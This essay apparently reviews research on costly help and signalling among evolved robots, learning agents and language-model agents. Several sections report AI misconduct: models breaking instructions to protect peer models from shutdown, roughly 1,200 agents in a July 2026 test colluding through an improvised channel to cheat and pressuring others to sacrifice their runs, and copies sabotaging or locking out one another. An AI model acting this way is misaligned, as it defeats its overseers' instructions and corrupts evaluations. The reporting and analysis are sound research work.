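The robots had no score to maximise. Each robot continually sent slightly altered copies of its genome to any robot nearby. After a lifetime of 400 steps, it deleted its own genome and picked one at random from those it had received. A genome could therefore spread only if the robots carrying it kept moving and met others.

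There were 800 food items, each holding up to 50 units. After a robot ate from an item, the food took time to grow back, in proportion to the amount eaten. The researchers varied the maximum regrowth delay from 25 to 400 steps and ran the simulation 600 times for each of 16 values. They measured a robot's sacrifice as the energy it had room for but left behind.

With short delays, most robots took nearly everything they could. Restraint appeared once the longest delay reached 100 steps and persisted at longer delays, although fewer robots stayed active as conditions got harsher. At a delay of 400 steps, the 800 items can supply at most 100 units per step, exactly what 100 robots use, so all the robots could stay active only if they wasted nothing.

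Leaving food behind made it available again sooner, when another robot might need it, and reduced the energy lost when a nearly full robot overate. It didn't increase the total supply, because an emptied item provided 50 units per full delay and a half-eaten one provided 25 units per half delay.

The robots seem to have evolved more restraint than was best for keeping robots active. When Montanier and Bredeche moved populations from a delay of 400 steps to one of 200, restraint dropped and the number of active robots rose, but restraint then returned and the number fell again. The researchers couldn't fully explain why the populations didn't keep the less restrained behaviour. Making robots favour received genomes that resembled their previous one roughly doubled the sacrifice, as one would expect if relatedness encourages it, but again left fewer robots active.

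The experiment used no score, but the researchers still chose the regrowth rule that made greed destructive and gave each robot's network an output that set how much to eat. Losing an agent was also less serious than in the survival game, because the group never permanently lost a body. A stopped robot could start again when a neighbour's genome reached it.

### Truthful and deceptive signals

Robots that can signal don't necessarily use signals to help. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of ten robots that searched for food, avoided poison and could flash a blue light. The four treatments varied whether the robots in a colony were related and whether selection acted on individual robots or whole colonies.

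Communication evolved readily when the robots were genetically similar and when selection acted on colonies. With both conditions in place, robots in 12 of 20 lines evolved to flash at the food, and the others came towards the light, according to National Geographic's *Evolving Robotspeak*. In the remaining eight lines, robots flashed at the poison and the others moved away. Communicating raised the robots' score by 14%. One system worked better than the other, but once a colony had established a system, it was harder for a more efficient one to evolve.

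Among unrelated robots selected individually, the ability to signal led to deception, which made the colonies do worse. A robot that reveals where the food is gives its rivals an advantage, so an honest signal can be an altruistic act. It then needs support from relatedness or group selection, as other forms of help do. The experiments were mostly simulations, but *Conditions for the Emergence of Communication*, a preprint of the work, reports that the evolved genomes produced the same behaviour in real robots.

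Researchers have since asked what information signals need to convey. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023) used simulated robots to study signals about distant food, like those in the honeybee's dance. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) asked whether robots will signal if the receiver can get the same information another way.

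This study simulated two e-pucks, small wheeled robots, searching a one-metre arena for a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it. Each could send a signal with no content, and its partner could detect the signal's direction and strength. The two robots had the same genome, and their score was the average time they spent on the food. When the researcher gave them a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped signalling altogether within 90 generations and spent 93% of their time on the patch.

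Without the compass, three runs each produced a different strategy. In one, the robots signalled only while on the food. In another, they signalled almost constantly while searching and less often on the food. In the third, they never signalled. Montes-Gonzalez tested the best team from each run with working signals, with no signals arriving, and with signals that seemed to come from a random direction. The table gives the share of time the robots spent on the food.

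| Strategy | Signals work | All signals lost | Direction is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on the food | 59% | 46% | 35% |
| Beacon | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| No signal | 57% | 57% | 57% |

For the robots that signalled on the food, a misleading message was worse than none because it sent the partner the wrong way. When every signal was lost, these robots also did worse than the team that had never learned to signal. Their lead over that team had been only about one percentage point while communication worked, and they lost eleven points when it failed. The beacon team's collapse is harder to interpret. As Montes-Gonzalez points out, its controller had evolved with an almost constant input, so removing the signal may have disrupted more than the flow of information.

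Signalling was more valuable where food was harder to find. Among teams that evolved in a larger arena, robots that signalled while on the food spent 55% of their time on it, compared with 39% for those that didn't signal and 23% for the beacon team. Three runs per arena are too few to show how often each strategy would evolve.

### Teams with a shared reward

The e-pucks had no reason to deceive each other, because anything that helped one robot raised the score of both. Many learning agents are in the same position. If an agent receives the full team reward, giving up something for its team isn't altruistic in the sense used here, since the agent may come out ahead. Experiments with such teams can still show what happens when a member or a message fails.

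In *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (2025), Pina and De Silva trained four agents to cut down 12 trees on a grid within 100 steps. Each tree required one to four agents to stand on it at once. The whole team earned 20 points per tree and lost 0.1 points per step. In some versions, each agent could also broadcast a message of ten numbers, and the agents had to learn what to send and how to use what they received.

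After 500,000 steps of training, one agent began to act at random. In half of the scenarios it recovered at 800,000 steps, and in the others it never did. It stayed in the game, so its teammates kept receiving its messages.

Performance fell sharply under every training method. If the faulty agent recovered, so did the team, and teams that communicated recovered faster. If it didn't, no method returned the team to its earlier course, and communicating teams did only slightly better than the others. Pina and De Silva suggest that the faulty agent's messages confused its teammates. In one of the trained teams, its messages looked very different from theirs. But teams without messages did no better, so confusion can't be the main cause. A simpler explanation is that some trees need all four agents, and an agent moving at random will rarely be in the right place.

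Pina and De Silva also tested one method with corrupted messages as well as the faulty agent. The team still learned the task if the agent recovered, and still failed if it didn't. This doesn't show that message failure is harmless, because the corruption applied the same reversible mathematical operation every time and so preserved all the original information. Agents that were still training could have learned to read the new code or to do without it, but they couldn't have decoded a message that never arrived. The study also didn't test message failure with every agent healthy, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

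### Agents that decide what is left for others

Helping counts as altruism here when each agent has its own reward. The master's thesis *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, 2025) based such a case on the film *The Platform*. Four agents live on the four floors of a tower. A platform with four units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent takes zero, one or two units. An agent earns a point for each unit it takes and loses a point if it starves. The agents then move to new floors at random.

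An agent on the top floor gives up a point by taking one unit instead of two. If everyone takes as much as possible, the upper two floors eat everything and the lower two get nothing, but the average is one unit, the same as when everyone takes one. Restraint therefore raises the total number of points only when it keeps an agent from starving. It works like insurance for agents that don't know which floor they will be on next, but an agent that takes one unit today can't be sure the others will do the same tomorrow.

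Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow, showed restraint between 30% and 70% of the time. Agents using Chen's method did so about 90% of the time. Each keeps a trust value, which rises when others leave food and falls when the agent goes hungry. Even after 200 rounds of training in which these agents had to take two units, their restraint recovered to about 90% by round 3,000. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *In Trust We Survive*, report success rates above 90% with a more general version of the method.

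Chen's algorithm builds restraint into the decision rule, although the reward contains no bonus for it. An agent that has high trust and isn't very hungry takes one unit, and one with low trust or severe hunger takes two. The experiment therefore shows that agents programmed to answer restraint with restraint can sustain it and return to it after a bad start, but not that self-interested learners would discover it. The 90% success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because the thesis counts taking either zero or one unit as a success, so an agent choosing at random would succeed two-thirds of the time.

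Agents in this tower can't send messages, but they can still misjudge each other. An agent on the third floor that finds one unit left can't tell which of the two agents above it took too much, and the trust rule treats both the same way. The penalty for dying is also small, at half the reward for taking a double helping.

An earlier simulation of the same film, in Scott, Dubied and Pitt's *Social Motives and Social Contracts in Cooperative Survival Games* (2022), placed 100 agents in a tower, replaced those that died, and let neighbours propose treaties limiting how much they would eat. The researchers programmed four types of behaviour instead of having the agents learn to be generous or selfish. In some experiments, poor health or a low floor pushed agents towards the more selfish types.

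In a tower of pure altruists, which never ate, all the agents died together, as did each group that replaced them. Agents that ate only when close to death almost never died. In a mixed population, one treaty produced worse results than no communication. It stopped applying when an agent became weak, and by then many agents had turned selfish and took far more food than could help them. A treaty that limited weak agents to two units of food worked much better. Scott and colleagues made every agent keep its treaties, so the first treaty failed because of its terms, not because of cheating or lost messages.

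### How few experiments vary both failures

Most of these experiments vary either who survives or what agents can tell each other.

| Experiment | Whose success counts | Agent loss | Message failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibel and colleagues | Each robot's | None within a trial | No messages |
| Johnson and colleagues | Each program's | Explosions and competition for space | Sensing on or off, with accuracy tested separately |
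| Montanier and Bredeche | Each genome's | Empty batteries | Not varied |
| Montes-Gonzalez | The team's | None | Signals lost or misdirected after evolution |
| Pina and De Silva | The team's | One agent acts at random but stays | Messages scrambled in a fixed way |
| Chen | Each agent's | Starvation | No messages |
| Scott and colleagues | Programmed behaviour | Starvation, with replacement | Communication on or off |

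Pina and De Silva come closest to varying both the loss of agents and the reliability of messages, but their faulty agent never leaves, their scrambled messages lose no information, and their agents share a reward. Scott and colleagues' agents do die, but the number of deaths depends on how the agents behave, so the researchers couldn't set it separately from communication.

A more direct test would give agents individual rewards and independently vary the chance that an agent dies permanently and the chance that a message is lost. The theory predicts that agents will stop returning favours if they die too often, even if every message arrives. It also predicts that agents will keep warning exact copies of themselves when many messages are lost, but will stop once too few warnings get through.

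## Language-model agents that help each other at their own cost

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks, reads about its situation and chooses what to do next. Unlike the robots and learning agents described so far, which began with few habits and acquired those their rewards favoured, it starts with many. It may share food or keep a promise without being rewarded, because it has learned from many texts in which people do these things.

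Each run of a language model is a separate agent, with its own task, memory and limited amount of computation. When the run ends, that agent is gone, though the developer can start another from the same model. An agent that makes a sacrifice to help another usually lowers its own chance of completing its task or ends its run early.

### Hunters with assigned dispositions

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers with language-model agents. Each agent loses health points over time and when injured, and it dies when they run out or when it reaches a maximum age. Gathering plants is safe but yields little. Hunting yields more, but a failed hunt injures the hunter, so it is better to hunt together. Agents can also send messages, give each other health points, reproduce, rob and fight.

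The researchers wrote one of four dispositions into each agent's prompt, the text that tells a model about its role and situation:

- **Universal** agents care about everyone, whatever the others are like.
- **Reciprocal** agents care only about those who show a similar concern for others.
- **Kin-focused** agents care about relatives and use everyone else.
- **Selfish** agents care only about themselves. They have offspring but don't look after them.

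Offspring inherited their parents' disposition. Each run began with two agents of each type. In the baseline setting, food was plentiful, agents had two rounds of communication before each action, and all agents could see one another's dispositions. The other settings each changed one of these conditions. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

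| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden dispositions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best when survival was easy. They accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own families, which eventually grew large enough to support themselves. With only one round of communication, kin-focused agents often waited for an explicit invitation to a risky hunt and didn't get one in time, while universal agents joined without an invitation.

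When dispositions were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and stopped cooperating with them. Universal agents didn't have to judge anyone, and they survived in all four runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that judging others puts agents at a disadvantage that unconditional helpers avoid. The same problem arises in the models of private reputation, where agents refuse to help those they have misjudged.

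The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Universal agents also survived in half of the baseline runs, and if hiding dispositions made no difference, a gap this large would appear about one time in seven. They didn't do best when communication was limited, even though that should also make other agents harder to judge. The decline of kin-focused agents is better supported. In each of the two settings where they died out, a difference from the baseline that large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time.

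Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, but the rules put them at a disadvantage. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent, which selfish agents don't provide. When food was scarce, some selfish agents also attacked each other because they saw each other as rivals who wouldn't help.

Since the dispositions are in the prompts, the simulation can't show whether a model would help others without being asked to. One kin-focused agent repeatedly gave health to its offspring until it could no longer recover, but it was following its instructions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the simulation's emergent result is which disposition comes to dominate. The results are therefore comparable to those of simulations with fixed strategies, such as Smirnov's, although Zhou and colleagues' agents can also talk, remember and misjudge each other.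 One setting limits communication and another hides information, but every message an agent sends arrives.

### Models that protect other models

In 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect each other without such instructions. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the original design. Eight leading models each played a critic in six scenarios. In some, the critic graded the work of another AI agent, its peer, and a low grade would lead to the peer's shutdown. In others, the critic managed files on a server that held the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and was about to close. If the critic followed its instructions faithfully, the peer would be lost. The researchers measured how often the critic broke them in a way that would preserve the peer.

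In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song says the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer. The critic learned about its history with the peer from documents or a summary of its memories. The researchers varied this history, giving the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Critics protected peers with a good history more often, but they protected the others too.

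The replication tested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history. The effect of a good history appeared again in most scenarios. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but for Gemini 3 Flash some differed by more than 20 points. The original team's own rerun of Gemini 3 Flash also differed from its published results. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

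The critic had no actual future with its peer, unlike the people who paid to save cooperative partners in Pleasant and Barclay's experiments. Any stake the critic had in its peer existed only in the story it was told.

It is also unclear how much the critic gave up. In one scenario, the researchers told it that it might be retrained or replaced if it disobeyed, but most scenarios had no such penalty. The study is good evidence that models sometimes help other models against instructions, but weaker evidence that they give something up to do so.

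The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, critics protected humans and AI agents at rates that didn't differ significantly, which is evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs.

According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, Potter said that "peer-preservation" described an outcome and didn't mean that the models wanted to save their peers. Some critics of the study suspected that the models had recognised the scenarios as tests, which could have changed their behaviour and made the results a poor guide to what models do in ordinary use.

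### Agents that risked their own runs

Clearer cases of costly help come from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer-security skills. Each was supposed to work alone, and many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found each other through an improvised channel. The three researchers work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

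The agents were mostly helping each other cheat on the test. Some of this help required an agent to risk failing its own task. Several agents that were running out of budget arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs ended. They would never see it themselves, and a malfunction could have made them fail their own tasks. One of them described this as altruistic in its written reasoning.

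Another agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently. It promised to report the result, but its transcript ended right after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes, the others became increasingly worried, concluded from its failure to answer that it was gone for good, and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Later sacrifices often involved recruiters. A coordinating agent assigned some long-running agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to take risks for the group. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to delay. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, saying that it had no score left to lose and that the information would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget but that it should go ahead out of fairness,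 and it appears to have decided to go ahead.

Many of these agents believed they had already failed, because they had seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and expected an automatic check to disqualify them. One of them still had a very large budget and worried that stopping early would forfeit its chance. After others urged it to make the sacrifice, it reasoned that its prospects were probably close to zero anyway and agreed.

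The agents feared a check that OpenAI wasn't using. An agent could have dishonestly received a passing score by submitting the answer it already had. Some agents therefore gave up more than they realised, and information about how to get past the check was useless to the others.

Not every agent went along. The agent that had first proposed leaving information behind prepared to do so, but then estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task. It cancelled the plan minutes before finishing. Another agent recognised part of the joint activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Simon (2026) argues in *The Crowd in the Machine* that it is more accurate to see the group as showing a range of responses than as a single actor.

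Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined the largest joint effort in its busiest hour. The apparent motives of 21 agents included helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. 97 agents wanted information about how the test would be scored, which they might have used themselves. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the AI analysts may have described the agents too charitably. They also don't estimate how many agents made sacrifices.

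### Training on a shared reward

One possible cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever has led to high rewards. If several agents receive a reward for their combined results, training can favour an agent that gives up its own chance of success to help the others.

Suppose five agents have separate tasks, each with a 0.3 chance of success. One agent could abandon its task and discover something that raises the other four agents' chances to 0.5. Each success is worth 1.

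| Expected reward | Nobody gives up | One agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that could give up, rewarded for its own success | 0.3 | 0 |
| Each of the other four, rewarded for its own success | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Every agent, rewarded for the group's total | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If each agent receives a reward only for its own success, training discourages giving up. If all of them receive the group's total, training encourages it. There are also intermediate cases, in which an agent receives its own score plus some fraction of the others' total. Giving up is then worthwhile if

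fraction × 0.8 > 0.3,

so the fraction must be greater than 0.375. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the fraction in place of relatedness. Unreliable messages raise the requirement. Even if agents share the reward fully, the information must reach each of the others more than 37.5% of the time.

Giving something up under a fully shared reward isn't altruistic, as with the tree-cutting team. But a model trained this way might keep the habit when only its own score counts, as in the July test. Selection can have a similar effect, as when callers keep dying for relatives who can no longer hear them.

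There is some evidence for this explanation. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in some parts of their training. OpenAI wrote in its report on the incident that it believes unplanned collaboration during training began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. Neither statement shows that the agents shared a reward, because agents can learn to work together while each is rewarded for its own answer. They can also learn to assist a coordinator without submitting an answer of their own, in which case they have no score to give up.

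Shared reward also can't explain every case of models helping each other. The replication of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of peer-protecting behaviour was 16.3% after the model learned from example answers, 17.5% after training on preferences between answers, and 15.1% in the final version. The behaviour was therefore present before the later stages, although the mix of the four kinds changed. These results come from only one model, and protecting a peer may have different causes from giving up one's own run.

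### Requests, human habits and little to lose

Agents may also make sacrifices because somebody asks them to. Developers train models to follow instructions, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have treated each other's messages as instructions. Many of the experiments in which agents sacrificed the most followed a request from a recruiter or explicit permission to go ahead. One agent reasoned that it should obey the group and that the coordinator expected a sacrifice. As Simon points out, any agent could initially post under any name, so an agent that obeyed a message might not have known who sent it.

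But requests don't explain why the early volunteers helped, some of whom left information for others on their own initiative, or why the critics in the other study protected their peers. Nobody had asked the critics to do this, and it went against their instructions.

Another possibility is that models imitate people. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios he would expect models to be protective because they learn from human data and humans are protective by default. Simon, who studied how people communicate in emergencies, sees the same patterns in the July incident. When people lose their usual means of communication, they gather on whatever channel remains, form new groups, and often make sacrifices to help strangers. In the replication, models protected humans and AI agents about equally, which also fits this explanation.

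However, human writing also contains plenty of betrayal and selfishness. Without an account of which human habits a model will copy and when, this explanation could fit almost any result. Simon notes that similar training or instructions could also have made the agents behave alike.

Finally, an agent that expects to fail has little to lose. If the agent in the five-agent example has only a 0.02 chance of success, it need only value the others' success at 2.5% of its own for giving up to be worthwhile. This fits the recruiters' preference for agents with small budgets, and the decision of the agent that cancelled its plan because it still had something to lose. But an agent with no chance of success gains nothing by helping, so its choice to help instead of simply stopping needs another explanation.

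This calculation also depends on the agent judging its chances correctly. If its real chance were 0.9, giving up would lower the group's expected total from 2.1 to 2.0. The agents in July made this kind of mistake when they assumed they had already failed.

Several of these explanations could apply to the same agent. Nearly all the agents in the incident were runs of a single model, so they might also have helped each other partly because they expected copies to decide alike, had made commitments in advance, or had a weak sense of where one agent ends and another begins. To tell the four main explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the conditions that each one depends on.

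| Explanation | When an agent should give up its own chance |
|---|---|
| Shared reward in training | When the others gain more than it loses, even if nobody asks |
| Following requests | When somebody asks, even if the others gain little |
| Human habits | When a person in its place might do so, for instance to help a friend |
| Little to lose | When its own chance is already close to zero |

The most informative test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with shared rewards and the other with individual rewards. Researchers would then give each copy a good chance of success and let it give up that chance to help strangers, without anyone asking it to. If only the copy trained on shared rewards did so, that would be strong evidence that shared rewards cause the altruism. If neither did until somebody asked, requests would be the more likely cause.

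The agents' written reasoning is less useful for this purpose, because the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its choice. Outside researchers also cannot repeat the July incident with the main model involved. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

### Teams that cooperate less well

Other language-model agents have been much less inclined to work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a computer game. Agents running older Claude models often produced conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Most newer models avoided such conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still combined most of its work.

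Agents with incompatible goals could become hostile. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging each other's work. With the most capable model, Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce. With two older models, most ended when one agent locked the others out, or didn't end at all.

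Being copies of one another didn't ensure that the agents cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma either. They could communicate, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

Most of the models also had trouble sharing and judging information, even when messages arrived intact. In one test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models, even though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In another test, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

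These results suggest that greater ability and training on human text don't necessarily give agents a strong tendency to help each other. They don't show that shared reward explains the July incident, because the models, tasks and instructions all differed. Anthropic's tests also didn't give agents a clear opportunity to sacrifice their own success for the others.

A team can also neglect a problem that any one of its members would have dealt with alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. Both the single agents and the teams had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no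 program could do both.

With the Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

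Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only about four points higher after the researchers accounted for these differences in behaviour. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

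Adding a volunteer to a rescue also gives each one less reason to go, but the programmers didn't seem to be saving themselves effort. They mostly kept to their assigned work. On the sepsis task, neither telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety nor having them review each other's work reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

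This fits the idea that agents' behavior depends heavily on what others ask of them. In July, agents took serious risks after a recruiter gave them a role. In the sepsis teams, agents left patients in danger when nobody was responsible for checking the whole program.

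## Is helping others a form of self-preservation?

An agent that saves its only partner may also be saving itself. Some people conclude from cases like this that all help is a form of self-preservation. The strongest version of this claim is that an agent accepts a loss for another only if doing so makes something that counts as the agent itself more likely to survive. On this view, apparent exceptions come from considering too short a period or defining the agent too narrowly.

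The claim is closely related to psychological egoism, the view that all of an agent's ultimate desires are for its own good. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Egoism is broader in one respect, since a person can want pleasure or fame without expecting to live longer because of it. Egoism is also only about motives, while the claim about self-preservation can be about either motives or effects. Much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these two meanings.

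There are at least four ways to defend the claim that helping others is a form of self-preservation. Other agents may keep the helper alive, its genes or copies may survive, it may have had reason to agree to a lottery to decide who makes the sacrifice, or the group may be its larger self.

### Others keep me alive

Large fish on coral reefs let small cleaner fish swim into their mouths to eat parasites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Trivers noted that a large fish under attack sometimes appears to wait for the cleaner to leave its mouth before fleeing. Waiting takes longer than swallowing the cleaner and makes a wound more likely. But the large fish often returns to the same cleaner, so it probably gains more from keeping the cleaner alive than from eating it.

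This version of the claim covers a lot of dangerous help, including rescues in the survival game that will very probably kill the helper. But it gives an agent no reason to accept certain death or, by Barclay's inequality, to save a partner it can replace immediately.

Rescuing a replaceable partner also helps protect the practice of rescue, but this usually gives an agent little self-interested reason to help. Although each agent may be abandoned next if everyone abandons replaceable partners, a single refusal usually does little damage to the practice. Suppose a rescuer loses 1 unit, a rescued agent gains 10, and refusing once lowers the refuser's own chance of a later rescue by one percentage point. Refusing then avoids a loss of 1 unit but creates an expected loss of only 0.1. The expected loss would be much larger if witnesses held the refusal against the agent, but that can't explain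 help that nobody sees.

A better reply is that agents rarely know whether a rescue will be fatal or whether a partner can be replaced, so a habit of helping can improve their own chances of survival on average. In the ten-step game with a loner survival probability of 0.5, suppose that one rescue in twenty is fatal to the rescuer and the rest are safe. An agent that always attempts the rescue has a 0.55 chance of surviving the game, compared with about 0.001 for one that never does. But this doesn't explain why an agent would attempt a rescue it knows will be fatal.

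Permanently weak agents also do badly under this version, since nobody needs a partner who can never help in return. A group might feed a lookout with a broken leg because the leg will heal, but it would have no such reason to feed one that had gone blind.

### My genes or copies survive

A honeybee that dies from stinging a mammal isn't preserving itself, but Hamilton's rule explains how its sacrifice can help the underlying trait spread. People sometimes conclude that the bee only seems altruistic and that its genes are selfish.

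The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to reject this conclusion. First, genes don't literally try to do anything, as Richard Dawkins, who popularised the phrase "selfish gene", admits. Second, any trait that evolves by natural selection must increase the frequency of the genes behind it, so every such trait can be explained in terms of selfish genes. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out that anyone who calls the bee's behaviour "really selfish" has to reserve the word "altruistic" for behaviour that can't evolve by natural selection.

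This version also changes what is being preserved, from an agent to a type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains numerical identity with the example of Sophia, who at 30 saves money for herself at 70. Young Sophia and old Sophia are one person, so she isn't being altruistic. Qualitative identity only means being alike. If Sophia instead paid for the retirement of a twin exactly like her, she would be giving her money to somebody else. Two worker bees, or two runs of the same language model, can be just as alike and still be two agents.

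The best reply, which applies to programs, is that perhaps a program should think of itself as the model and regard each run as something like a day in its life. Ending one run early would then be a small loss.

But on this view, the program has little reason to rescue its copies either. As long as somebody keeps the weights, the model survives whether 500 runs succeed or none do. In the July 2026 incident, agents gave up their own chances to help other runs pass a test, and nothing suggests the model would have disappeared if those runs had failed. Hamilton's rule avoids this problem because it depends on how many bearers of a trait are saved. However, an interest in having many copies is different from an interest in survival, because one copy is enough for the model to survive.

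This version most obviously leaves out unrelated individuals, although Hamilton later stressed that the shared trait matters rather than kinship itself. If the gene for helping also led its bearers to a particular feeding ground, helping could spread among strangers who met there.

### Models that believe they are facing themselves

A self-interested agent might also cooperate with a copy because the two are likely to make the same choice. This reason doesn't depend on whether the copy survives. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether language models behave differently when they believe they are playing against themselves.

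The models played a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8. Both players get 16 points if they contribute everything and 10 if they contribute nothing.

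Let d be how much more likely the other player is to contribute a point if this player does. Contributing then goes with a higher expected payoff when

0.8 × d > 0.2,

so d must be greater than 0.25. For an exact copy with the same instructions and information, d could be close to 1.

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or, falsely, the model itself. They also told some models to prioritise the collective good and others to maximise their own points, and gave the rest only the rules. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when models were told they were playing themselves, in games where both players had the same kind of instructions.

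| Model | Experiment | Collective | Neutral | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

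The large increases in contributions among selfish models in the first experiment would be expected if they reasoned that a copy would choose as they did. But this reasoning doesn't explain why all four models contributed less under collective instructions. Long and Teplica suggest that the collective models may have been wary of being exploited by an opponent with their own abilities.

For the second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped asking the models for their reasoning, and stopped reminding them every round whom they were playing. All the changes in the table shrank to less than a point, and two of the increases under selfish instructions became decreases. The reminders may have caused some of the original effect. In one game, Sonnet 4 counted seven reminders and interpreted them as a growing emphasis on competition.

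Only the third experiment used real copies, with four in each game. With the pool split four ways, a contributed point returns 0.4 to each player, so d must exceed 0.5. Under collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when told it was playing against itself, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Under selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, whereas Llama 4 started defecting earlier. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

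So these experiments don't show that models in general cooperate more, or less, with themselves. The researchers also didn't test naming a different model as the opponent, so some of the effect could come from giving the opponent any name instead of calling it "another AI agent". Similarity alone isn't enough to make agents cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies made the same choice, which was to defect.

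### I would have agreed in advance

After the July incident, some people argued that even a selfish agent could have had reason to sacrifice itself. Take the five agents from the shared-reward example, one of which can give up its own chance of success to raise the others' from 0.3 to 0.5. If they draw lots, each agent has a four-in-five chance of being helped. Its overall chance of success before the draw is therefore

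0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4.

This is better than 0.3, so all five should agree to the lottery.

The difficulty comes after the draw, when the loser has a 0.3 chance if it breaks the agreement and none if it keeps it. If something forces the loser to comply, the agents can safely agree. The more ambitious argument is that a rational agent would comply without being forced, and even without an actual lottery, because being disposed to comply makes it do better on average.

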